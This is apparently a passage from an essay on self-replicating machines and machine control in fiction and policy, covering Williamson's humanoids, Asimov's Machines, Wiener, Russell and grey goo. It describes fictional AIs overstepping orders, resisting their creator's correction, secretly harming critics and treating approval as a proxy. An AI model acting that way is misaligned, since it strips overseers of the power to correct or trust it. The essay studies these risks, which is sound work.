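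Better evidence for that comes from Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, explains that Tierra's programs copied themselves with occasional errors while competing for memory and processor time. Faster and more efficient programs took over. Small parasites also appeared, which had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' code to do it. This was selection among machines, at least in software, and it favoured economy much as Lem supposed. But by about 2020 no such system had kept innovating as living things do. After an early burst of novelty, they settled into a more or less stable state.

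### The Moon factory and the Lifemaker

In the summer of 1980, a group of engineers and scientists spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara studying automation for NASA. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), has a chapter on a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed", which would use local materials to grow into a full factory and then make others. Operators on Earth could reprogram it and improve or enlarge each new generation as human needs changed. The design was attractive because it would increase production quickly. The year before the study, a NASA working group had calculated that a fixed lunar factory would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that copied itself would take less than twenty.

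The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how such a machine could copy itself. Some people thought this impossible in principle, because the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts, with a memory tape that specifies which part to pick up next and how to join it to the others. When it has built a second machine, it copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, because the machine can duplicate it without interpreting it.

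In James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), an alien civilisation sends out robot factory ships about a million years ago to prepare other worlds for settlement. Radiation from a supernova damages one ship, which drifts for a hundred thousand years, lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts making faulty copies. The copies compete and evolve into an ecology of machines, including humanoid robots with a civilisation and a religion devoted to the Lifemaker who created them. The settlers never come. Unlike Lem's planet, Titan has produced minds whose welfare matters, and when people arrive from Earth the danger is that they will enslave the robots.

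Hogan's novel resembles the NASA study because the study influenced it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) state in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the lunar factory team's results "directly inspired" the book. Robert Freitas belonged to the team and edited its report, so he has an interest in saying so, but the dates fit and the two works share a very specific premise.

Fiction had some part in the study too, though a much vaguer one. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, promoted self-replicating factories in a speech in September 1979 and remarked that the idea had appeared in fiction long before anyone proved it possible. He credited his own version to the physicist Freeman Dyson. The science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle attended a preparatory symposium in June 1980, where the idea of a self-replicating lunar factory seems to have excited people most. No science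 fiction writers took part in the study itself.

The decision to study full self-replication has a better documented cause. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders had quietly agreed to avoid the subject because it was controversial. Frosch, the head of NASA, came in person in the third week and insisted that somebody work on it, and four participants broke away to form a new team. His visit changed the team's work, though he may have had a story in mind. NASA did not fund the project after he left in 1981.

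The NASA engineers had worries similar to those raised by Hogan's evolving factories. According to *More Recent Developments*, they took the possibility of losing control as seriously as Butler had. Their report suggested that a machine able to reproduce in surroundings nobody had prepared for it would probably need to reprogram itself to some extent. That ability would let it survive on the Moon but could also lead it away from its original purpose.

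Freitas and Merkle later proposed preventing the machines from evolving by keeping human control over either their instructions or their supply of raw materials. They also proposed a legal ban on self-replicators that were not inherently safe. Alex Ellery, a space robotics researcher at Carleton University, has suggested a built-in limit on the number of times a machine can replicate, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

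A cap on copying works without a stop order, so it does not matter whether the machine would accept one. It would have dealt with the metal seeds in "Autofac", but not with the mines and trucks, which were a danger before the network copied itself. Stopping those in the same way would require a limit on running time, with the factories shutting down unless somebody renewed their permission. But the war destroyed the knowledge of how to send the network any message, including a renewal. The factories would have shut down on schedule, and the settlements would have lost their only supply of food while the bombs were still falling.

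## Williamson's humanoids and the danger of literal obedience

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) look after people so closely that nobody may open a door or thread a needle, whereas the factories in "Autofac" deliver the milk and otherwise leave the settlers alone. Williamson's story came out in *Astounding Science Fiction* under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" John W. Campbell, the author of "Twilight", edited the magazine. In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that reprints the story, Moskowitz (1966) describes how Campbell pushed his writers to ask what new technology would do to people's everyday behaviour. Williamson answered with a story set mostly in one family's house.

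### A free trial

Underhill sells clumsy household robots called androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop selling small, black, graceful robots called humanoids. A single brain on the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away, controls them all. Each wears a plate with the words "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which the humanoids call the Prime Directive.

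The humanoids take over Two Rivers without violence. Every household gets a free trial, and those who want the full service sign over their property. Underhill refuses to sign and loses his business anyway. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans, and the judges who hear the case already have humanoid assistants.

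Many readers would accept the first restriction. Underhill drives through a red light, and a humanoid doing police work politely asks him to be careful until every car has a humanoid driver. Then he finds that the doors in his rebuilt house have no knobs. The humanoids take his tools, his son's football and skates, and his wife Aurora's needles. They stop her from cooking because stoves are hot and knives are sharp, and they remove her novels because the stories are about unhappy people in danger. They take her sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life. When Underhill sarcastically suggests a set of wooden blocks for the game room, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and offers him plastic ones.

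Each ban removes a real risk, so it is hard to say which one Underhill should have refused. Nobody has told the humanoids how much safety is enough, and they can always make people a little safer.

Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin for a different reason. She wanted to be a great musician, and the humanoids give her excellent lessons, but she could never be as good as they are. She would have stopped playing even if the humanoids had banned nothing. But Williamson probably overstates how common this reaction would be. He lists chess among the things the humanoids do better than people, and chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s without putting people off the game.

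### What happens to those who object

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He believed in them until a stranger crossed burning lava beds on foot to shoot him. The humanoids seized the stranger and took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids because they existed to make men happy. The humanoids told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the directive.

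The humanoids use the absence of complaint as a proxy for happiness, and surgery reliably produces people who do not complain. They count a man as happy even if surgery has only left him unable to want what he lacks.

In a garage flat, Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon meant to destroy Wing IV by setting off a nuclear reaction in its seas. It doesn't work. Sledge collapses, and the humanoids operate on him. According to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids explain that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. On the way home, Underhill hastily assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. He would say so whether or not it was true, so the humanoids can no longer learn whether he is happy by asking him.

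In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the story's emotion to his early childhood on a ranch in the mountains of Mexico. His mother was terrified of the surroundings and kept him in a crib for too long. He said he had felt overprotected by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them".

### Serve, obey, guard

The magazine's blurb identifies protection as the problem, and "guard" is indeed the most damaging word in the directive. A machine that only serves and obeys has to wait until somebody wants something, but one that also guards people can act even when they refuse. The directive does not specify which comes first when an order conflicts with safety, and the humanoids always choose safety. When Underhill first orders one out of his house, it answers that it cannot leave unless Aurora, who accepted the trial, requests it. When she later wants to be rid of them all and is in tears, the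 humanoid tells her that its function is to serve all men forever.

The problem is partly that the humanoids interpret "harm" broadly enough to include the effects of sweets and sad novels. If Sledge had limited the word to death and serious injury, Aurora could have kept her sweets and novels. She would still have lost the car, the stove and her archery set, because all of these occasionally kill people. If he had extended "harm" to include the loss of freedom, the humanoids could have weighed a broken arm against a childhood without football. That would be a great improvement, but the humanoids would still make the decision.

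The natural fix is to add another rule, and Sledge had already tried that. He built in an order that the humanoids must not interfere with his freedom, touch him or enter the place where he is unless he asks. The order keeps them out of the garage flat, where Underhill can still work the door himself, and lets the two men carry tools out past a humanoid washing dishes. But when Sledge went to the central tower to change the directive, the humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship, because he had also designed the system to protect the directive from human meddling, and that protection took priority over his freedom. On a later attempt they captured his ship, took his weapons and let him go.

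A rule protecting everybody's freedom would raise the same question of priority. It would give way whenever there is danger, which is when people need it, if it ranked below guarding, and it would make the humanoids stand aside for a murderer if it ranked above. Any compromise would require someone to specify which dangers justify which kinds of interference, much as the makers of the watchbirds would have had to define murder. Surgery could also defeat the rule without breaking it, because a patient who now wants only card games and walks in the park is free to do everything he wants.

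Sledge had good reasons for making the directive so hard to change. His discovery had led to a war that killed almost everything on Wing IV, and afterwards politicians and adventurers wanted unrestricted machines to loot other planets. He wanted to protect a good goal from these people and had not considered that the goal itself might be the problem. Many AI researchers expect that a capable system would resist changes to its goal even if nobody designed it to, because keeping the goal makes achieving it more likely. Williamson's story illustrates that argument poorly, because Sledge designed the humanoids to resist.

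### Kept in cells and hover chairs

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who are nearly as helpless as the Underhills, although no machine set out to protect them. They live underground, each alone in a small cell with buttons for food, music, clothing and a hot bath, and they talk to one another through screens. Vashti, who lectures on music, dislikes travelling even to see her son Kuno. Her society kills babies who seem likely to grow up strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in such a life. The humanoids also adjust people to suit the service, but later in life.

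Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. He tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will but "we cannot make it do our will now". This is mostly because each worker understands only a small part of the Machine and nobody understands all of it. When gasping sounds begin to interrupt the music and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain and then get used to it. The repair apparatus is breaking down too. When the Machine finally stops, nearly everyone underground dies, leaving only a few outcasts on the surface.

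Forster's people are therefore in much more physical danger than Williamson's. The humanoids' service may well last forever, which makes it terrible to Sledge. Forster's Machine offers comfort only while it works, but people lose the strength and knowledge they would need to live without it.

Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, opens on an abandoned Earth, where a small robot is still compacting rubbish about 700 years after the people left. Their descendants live on a spaceship, the Axiom, where they ride in hover chairs, drink their meals and have grown so fat that they can hardly stand. No rule forbids them from getting up, and two passengers who are knocked away from their screens quickly discover they enjoy the pool and the stars.

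The only real obstacle is the ship's autopilot. Centuries earlier, the head of the company that owned the ship decided that Earth could never recover and secretly ordered the autopilots not to return. A living plant now shows that he was wrong, but the autopilot calls it irrelevant. The captain gets to his feet, struggles with the autopilot and switches it off by hand. This cheerful ending is possible only because a designer left a manual control within a person's reach. Sledge deliberately left none, and by the end of Forster's story nobody would know how to use one.

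### Asimov's kinder machines

Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws, which he first stated in full in 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders that do not conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the two writers, argues that Williamson's directive makes the same basic points more briefly. That seems right, because Asimov's phrase about inaction imposes the same duty as Williamson's word "guard". Asimov states openly that safety comes before obedience, whereas people in Two Rivers learn from experience that the humanoids follow this order.

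In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which also appeared in *Astounding*, four computers called the Machines manage the world economy. By 2052 war and poverty have almost disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes. He suspects the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement, of sabotaging them by ignoring their instructions, and wants to suppress the movement.

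Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. Each has damaged the career or business of somebody connected with the Society. The Machines have extended the first law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer if they lost control. So they slightly harm a few opponents, and keep quiet about it because the truth would hurt people too.

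Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. She argues that humanity never controlled its own future, because economic and social forces that nobody understood always decided it. This is a serious argument, and it has no counterpart in "With Folded Hands", where the people of Two Rivers were managing tolerably before the humanoids came. If the alternative to the Machines is another world war, people lose little by giving up a say they never really had. The Machines are also far milder than the humanoids, because they remove opponents from their posts but leave their minds intact.

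The argument's weak point is that Calvin has to trust the Machines' idea of what is good for humanity. She admits that only they know what it requires and they will not tell. People could at least argue about the causes of a depression or a war and try to prevent the next one. Aurora Underhill can see what she has lost, but if Asimov's Machines had the humanoids' idea of harm, nobody would find out until very late. The early signs would be the same minor errors, all of which harm the Machines' critics.

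### From the monkey's paw to King Midas

Wiener moved from stories to expert argument in his 1960 article, which he first gave as a lecture to scientists in Chicago the previous December. He does not mention Williamson, so there is no sign that the humanoids influenced him. He cites the sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw, and the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie from a sealed vessel. He writes that such tales assume that "the agencies of magic are literal-minded".

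This is a good description of the apprentice's broom, which keeps fetching water because nobody has told it to stop, but not of the genie, who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The paw is a doubtful case. The father's wish for £200 does not require his son's death, and in Jacobs's story a holy man enchanted the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will be sorry. A machine could produce the same result without spite. The wish does not require the son to be kept safe, so a machine looking for the easiest way to get £200 has no reason to avoid one that kills him.

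Wiener's conclusion applies only to machines that act too fast for people to correct them in time. If we use such a machine, he writes, we must be sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". When people can still step in, a wrong purpose may lead to nothing worse than some unsold bottles. They can therefore protect themselves either by choosing exactly the right purpose or by keeping the power to intervene, but Sledge did neither.

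Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes Wiener's warning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and illustrates it with the story of King Midas. In Ovid's version, the god Bacchus grants Midas his wish that whatever he touches turn to gold, and his bread and wine turn to gold too. expanding.mind's *Human Compatible*, an outline of the book, defines the "King Midas problem" as a machine that has the wrong objective and achieves it exactly. The tale illustrates this better than "The Monkey's Paw" because Bacchus isn't trying to teach Midas a lesson, and the harm comes entirely from the king's own words. The paperclip maximiser illustrates the same problem with a factory.

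In the old tales, someone who understands the magic can still cancel it. Bacchus lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, and the sorcerer comes home in time to stop the broom. In "With Folded Hands" the machines guard most carefully against the person who understands them best, which is closer to what worries Russell.

Writers still regularly use the Midas story. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, applies it to an advanced AI that receives a badly thought-out prompt. Wiener and Russell applied it to objectives that engineers build into machines, whereas a prompt is a request in ordinary language that the machine has to interpret.

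### Would it not know what we meant?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a machine clever enough to turn the world to gold would surely know that Midas also wanted to eat. He ridicules the idea of an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet causes havoc through basic misunderstandings.

Rob Bensinger had given the usual reply in the title of a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Knowing what somebody wants helps a machine predict what will please or upset them, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on what its makers built it to pursue. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraceptives anyway.

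Sledge's visit to the tower illustrates the reply. He says he never meant anyone to apply the directive so thoroughly. The humanoids follow him in and stop him because they understand what he is about to do, not because they have misunderstood him. A story can show that this combination of understanding and indifference is coherent, but not how likely real machines are to have it.

Pinker's objection has become stronger in one way since Williamson's day. Sledge had to build his directive into relays, and any exception he failed to foresee was permanently missing. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and their developers train them to give answers that people approve of. A developer can therefore aim for "do what the person meant" and rely on the model's understanding to supply the exceptions. For example, a user who asks for a breakfast recipe doesn't have to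 specify that the food must be safe to eat.

But training may not give a system quite the goal of doing what people meant. A system that has learned to win approval will usually do what people meant, because they usually approve of it. Approval is still only a proxy, though, and the grinning patient on Wing IV approved of the humanoids. It is also unclear whose meaning counts. Aurora wanted the free trial when her husband didn't, and she changed her mind after a few weeks of it.

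Wiener probably would not have found the objection reassuring. He compared machines to educated Greek slaves, who must often have ended up controlling their less intelligent Roman masters. He argued that owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". On this view, a machine that understands our purposes better than we do is also better able to get around our orders.

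Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. According to expanding.mind's summary, such machines would ask permission, defer to people and accept correction. A humanoid built this way might have fitted Underhill's doorknobs and watched whether he used them. It would have taken his anger as a sign that it was wrong about what he wanted. Williamson's humanoids instead treat anger as an illness, and Asimov's Machines treat disobedience as an error to correct for. The remedy works only while the machine remains unsure, because a machine that is confident it knows what Underhill wants has little reason to keep asking him.

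## Grey goo in engineering, fiction and policy

The self-replicators in the grey goo scenario only gather material and copy themselves, so they could not learn from anyone, whereas Russell's uncertain machine would learn from Underhill's anger. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public. By 2004 he was calling grey goo an obsolete distraction. A famous magazine essay, a bestselling novel, a royal scare and several opinion surveys came in between, so the influence of this story is easier to trace than that of Bradbury's house or Williamson's humanoids.

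### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler imagined an "assembler", a factory smaller than a living cell. Conveyors bring it molecules, and a robot arm about a hundred atoms long fixes them in place, following instructions on a tape. The assembler is a version of von Neumann's self-copying machine that builds from a bottle of chemicals instead of a sea of spare parts. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimates that the parts contain under 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes.

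Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Each copy also starts building copies, so the population doubles every round and reaches 2 to the power of 36, or 68,719,476,736. If only the first machine did the work, it would make 36 copies in the same time.

Those 68 billion machines would weigh only a milligram or two. After another 30 rounds, which take a little over eight hours, they would weigh more than a ton. Anyone watching would see almost nothing for the first ten hours and then have little time to react.

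Drexler adds that the chemicals would run out long before the machines could outweigh the Earth, so his arithmetic applies only while someone replenishes the supply. The book's more frightening claim is that replicators might feed themselves outdoors. He wrote that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". They need not be grey or gooey. The name "grey goo" was meant to stress that machines able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

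Scientists and novelists had described runaway replicators before Drexler did. The physicist Freeman Dyson raised the concern in a 1972 lecture, and Freitas and Merkle think he was perhaps one of the earliest scientists to do so. In John Sladek's comic novel *The Reproductive System* (1968), a failing doll company gets government money to build boxes that copy themselves, and the boxes start eating all the metal they can find. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), a biologist injects himself with intelligent cells he has made, which spread and transform most of the life in North America. The cells preserve the minds of the people they absorb. Drexler's replicators, by contrast, need no intelligence to be dangerous, and unlike Lem's swarm, they don't need to be provoked.

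### Heat and sulphur

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to check Drexler's "matter of days". "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Living things are the obvious food because they supply both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains little of either. Freitas estimated the mass of all life at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, with enough carbon to make replicators weighing slightly under a quarter of that. If a single machine and its descendants each copied themselves every 100 seconds and met no obstacles, they would convert all of that life in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

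One obstacle is distance. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to spread from one place to the whole planet, but only 40 minutes if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites. A leak from one laboratory would therefore spread far more slowly than a planned attack.

Heat is harder to get around. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The planet has to radiate all of that heat into space. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is

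t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat that the doubling gives off, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature and S is the heat it gets from sunlight. The constants ε and σ describe how well a warm surface radiates. A hotter planet radiates much more, so faster copying means a hotter planet. Replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas thought observers would notice at once, would need about 20 months. At the boiling point of water the last doubling could be over in 12 days, but by then they would be boiling their food.

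With the planet at an average of 27°C, heat would start to slow the replicators when they weighed only 0.001 per cent as much as all living things. The 17 further doublings needed to match the weight of all living things would take about seven months.

Some elements are also scarce. The designs Freitas examined were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which he used as a sample of living matter, contains only about 0.2 per cent. This shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower.

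Some of these limits are firmer than others. A designer could look for a material with less sulphur. The heat limit depends on inefficient chemistry. If building each kilogram took a thousandth of the energy, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without producing enough heat to boil anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency. After billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

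Freitas thought an accident highly unlikely, because a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate effort to build. The worst near-term risk he could see was simple replicators that eat a single uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in roads. He also argued that good monitoring would reveal any attack on the living world early enough to stop it. But detection alone would not stop an attack, and his optimism depends on defenders already having nanomachines as sophisticated as the ones they are fighting.

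### Joy's call to give it up

Freitas dated his paper April 2000. That month *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He wanted researchers to "relinquish" the most dangerous work. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of these groups, the Canadian ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

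Freitas and Merkle reply that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would not stop the research and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. The claim about responsible groups is plausible if the research would continue despite a ban, but that is a prediction about politics, and it may well depend on how hard the technology is to build.

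Drexler had proposed a kind of planetary immune system as a defence. Joy objected in *Wired* that it might attack the living world itself, a failure much like that of Sheckley's Hawks.

Relinquishment has since returned as a serious proposal in biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might escape immune systems and natural predators. They recommended that nobody make such bacteria. Their case is stronger than Joy's in one respect, because bacteria already copy themselves in the wild, whereas Joy had to assume that someone could build a self-replicating assembler.

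### *Prey* and the film that never came

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* appeared in the week of Thanksgiving 2002 and became a number one bestseller. A company called Xymos, working in the desert with secret military money, makes a swarm of tiny robots to act as a flying camera. Wind scatters the swarm, so the programmers give it code modelled on how predators hunt. Part of the swarm escapes, multiplies, learns and begins to kill.

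In Drexler's grey goo scenario, replicators would destroy people by using up the living world around them. Crichton's swarm instead stalks its victims, which makes a better thriller and brings the story closer to a robot revolt. Still, Crichton's debt to Drexler is well documented. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, points out that Crichton opened the book with a quotation from Drexler, cited him in the introduction and listed him twice in the bibliography.

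According to a review in The New Atlantis, the novel's real villain was human stupidity, greed and recklessness. Some journalists took the novel more literally. Techdirt's *Attack Of The Killer Dust* complained that *Business Week* was using the book to list reasons to fear nanotechnology, in an article that also quoted Crichton saying that his stories were fiction and that he was optimistic about technology.

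The historian McCray recalls that his father picked *Prey* off his shelf and read it during a visit in 2004. Two years later, his father described nanotechnology as tiny machines that scientists are trying to build, and added that "we have to be careful because they might take over."

Officials worried that millions of readers would think the same. The United States had launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, and its supporters wanted Congress to write it into law. McCray recalls that people at meetings in 2005 and 2006 regularly discussed how a film of *Prey* might affect public opinion, though no film came out. The National Science Foundation, which funds research for the American government, announced in late 2004 that it wanted a centre to study nanotechnology's effects on society, and funded two a year later.

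McCray helped to write the proposal for one of those centres. He thinks *Prey* gave such research at least an indirect push, but says it would be an overstatement to credit the novel with starting the national effort. If he is right, the novel influenced officials because they expected it to frighten readers, whether or not it did.

### The Prince and the Royal Society

In January 2003 the ETC Group published *The Big Down*, a hostile report on nanotechnology. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, warned that new technologies might threaten human survival. That spring newspapers reported that Prince Charles, now King Charles III, was worried too, and headlines named grey goo as the reason. McCray attributes the attention partly to timing, because the SARS epidemic and fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction had already made people nervous. In July 2004 the Prince wrote in the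 *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

The British government had by then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating nano-robots in the foreseeable future. It focused much more on manufactured particles so small that they might behave in unfamiliar ways in lungs or soil, and advised factories and laboratories to treat them as hazardous for the time being.

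As part of this work, pollsters interviewed about 1,000 British adults. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004) reports that 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could offer a definition, right or wrong. Of those who offered one, 68 per cent thought the technology would make things better. Most people in Britain had not heard of nanotechnology, even after a year of headlines about grey goo.

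Drexler believes that grey goo drew attention away from more serious dangers. This may be true of weapons, but it is harder to show for nanoparticles. ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) reported that people in Europe and North America were openly discussing the health and environmental risks of nanoscale materials, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* called the safety of these materials the one issue on which a broad consensus was forming. The alarm over grey goo may even have helped by getting officials to look at nanotechnology at all.

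The academy's president, Lord Broers, was still responding to the scare in April 2005. BBC News' *Lecture sings praises of nanotech* (2005) reports that he called the idea of nano-robots running amok "speculative and unproven". The BBC described this as debunking a myth, which is a stronger claim than he made.

### A factory with rubber feet

Some scientists thought the assembler itself was impossible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that an arm made of atoms would have fingers too fat to work among other atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that living cells build molecular machines without fingers. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley told him, "You and people around you have scared our children."

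Drexler himself retreated the following June in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix for the journal *Nanotechnology*. Its argument rests on what a manufacturer would want and does not dispute the physics. A replicator that works outdoors has to carry its own instructions, find its own fuel and process whatever material it meets. A desktop factory can take purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, which makes it simpler and more efficient. It can still make another factory, so production can grow by doubling, but production stops when somebody cuts off the supply. Dick's autofacs, by contrast, are dangerous largely because they fetch their own ore.

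Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. He wished he had described the desktop factory sooner, so that people would have pictured "a bulky machine with a fan, small rubber feet" instead of a swarm. He also regretted the catchy name "grey goo" and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He still believed it would have been irresponsible to promote the benefits of nanotechnology without mentioning the risks.

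*Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, a BBC report (Rincon, 2004), was only partly right that Drexler had backed away from his famous claim. He no longer pictured nanotechnology as a crowd of free-living machines that might escape by accident, but he still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication.

The argument about incentives also covers only people who want to make useful things cheaply, but people write computer viruses even though they gain nothing from most of the victims. Drexler accepted this in part, since he thought the chief danger was what people deliberately do with powerful technology.

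The video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) suggests another gap. In the game, a company sells military robots that can copy themselves and burn living matter as fuel. Phoenix and Drexler thought no manufacturer needed these abilities, but an army far from its supply lines might pay well for them. The robots stop obeying orders, the company has left no back door in their encryption, and nobody can break it before the robots have consumed all life on Earth.

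### Whether *Prey* frightened anyone

In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University published the first representative national survey of American opinion on nanotechnology, based on telephone interviews with 1,536 adults. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg 2005), a review of 20 studies for a network of science museums, reports that 8 per cent of respondents had read or talked about *Prey*, and that this did not significantly predict how they weighed the risks against the benefits. McCray cites the same survey as finding that *Prey* made people more positive about nanotechnology. The novel did not make people more afraid according to either account. The accounts may differ because a small positive difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other factors.

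Eight per cent of 1,536 is only about 120 people, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Readers had also chosen the book themselves, perhaps because they already liked technology, and none of the studies in Flagg's review randomly assigned people to read it.

The survey also asked which of five risks it was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the answers:

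| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 32% |
| Nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

Foresight, which Drexler had helped to found, took this as proof that the public had heard its balanced message "loud and clear". That is hard to believe, because surveys at the time found that fewer than half of Americans had heard of nanotechnology. People probably chose risks they already knew about, such as surveillance. The Washington Times (2004) urged policy-makers to keep supporting the field, noting that 80 per cent of those polled were not worried.

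Flagg describes a second American survey, of 706 adults, in which 16 per cent agreed that nanotechnology "may lead to the uncontrollable spread of very tiny self-replicating robots" and 60 per cent agreed that it may lead to a loss of privacy. Respondents only had to agree that the robots might spread, so the 16 per cent figure suggests that the image had reached some people without convincing many.

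Joy's essay seems to have done no better. In 2001, before *Prey*, William Bainbridge asked 3,909 online volunteers whether they agreed with statements about technology. Fewer than one in ten agreed that twenty-first-century technologies were threatening to make humans an endangered species, which is almost word for word the essay's subtitle. The volunteers were not a fair sample of the public, but people who were online in 2001 and willing to answer questions about nanotechnology were probably more likely than most to have come across Joy's argument.

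Joachim Schummer used purchase data instead of interviews. In Amazon's data on books bought by the same customers, he found no direct link between *Prey* and any non-fiction book. If the novel worried its readers, it did not noticeably lead them to study the subject.

Cobb also found that attitudes changed by about 10 per cent at most when telephone interviewers gave people extra facts about the risks or benefits of nanotechnology. These results give little reason to expect a frightening novel to cause a large and lasting change across a whole population, although an hour spent reading one may have more effect than a few sentences over the telephone.

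### What carries over to AI

Officials who fear a public panic about AI could learn from the coffee-table conversations about *Prey*. The people who had those conversations overestimated how much a bestselling novel and a phrase popular with newspapers had changed public opinion. The surveys cannot show that the same is true of AI, because people can try AI for themselves, while few Americans in 2004 had knowingly used anything they would have called nanotechnology.

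The argument that calmed Drexler does not apply as easily to AI. A desktop factory is just as useful when it has to stay plugged into the wall, but an AI system that has to wait for approval at every step is slower and costs more to run, so companies have a reason to sell systems that act on their own. Drexler later made a similar proposal for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that people could get the benefits from many limited services without building a single agent with long-range goals of its own. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that systems that act on their own would tend to outperform those that only give advice. If Branwen is right, the market gives companies a reason to build the riskier kind of AI, though it gave them none to build free-living replicators.

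Freitas's limits do not apply well to AI either. A self-copying AI program would be constrained by its need for computers and electricity, but it would not have to consume biomass, and its copies would not warm the planet noticeably.

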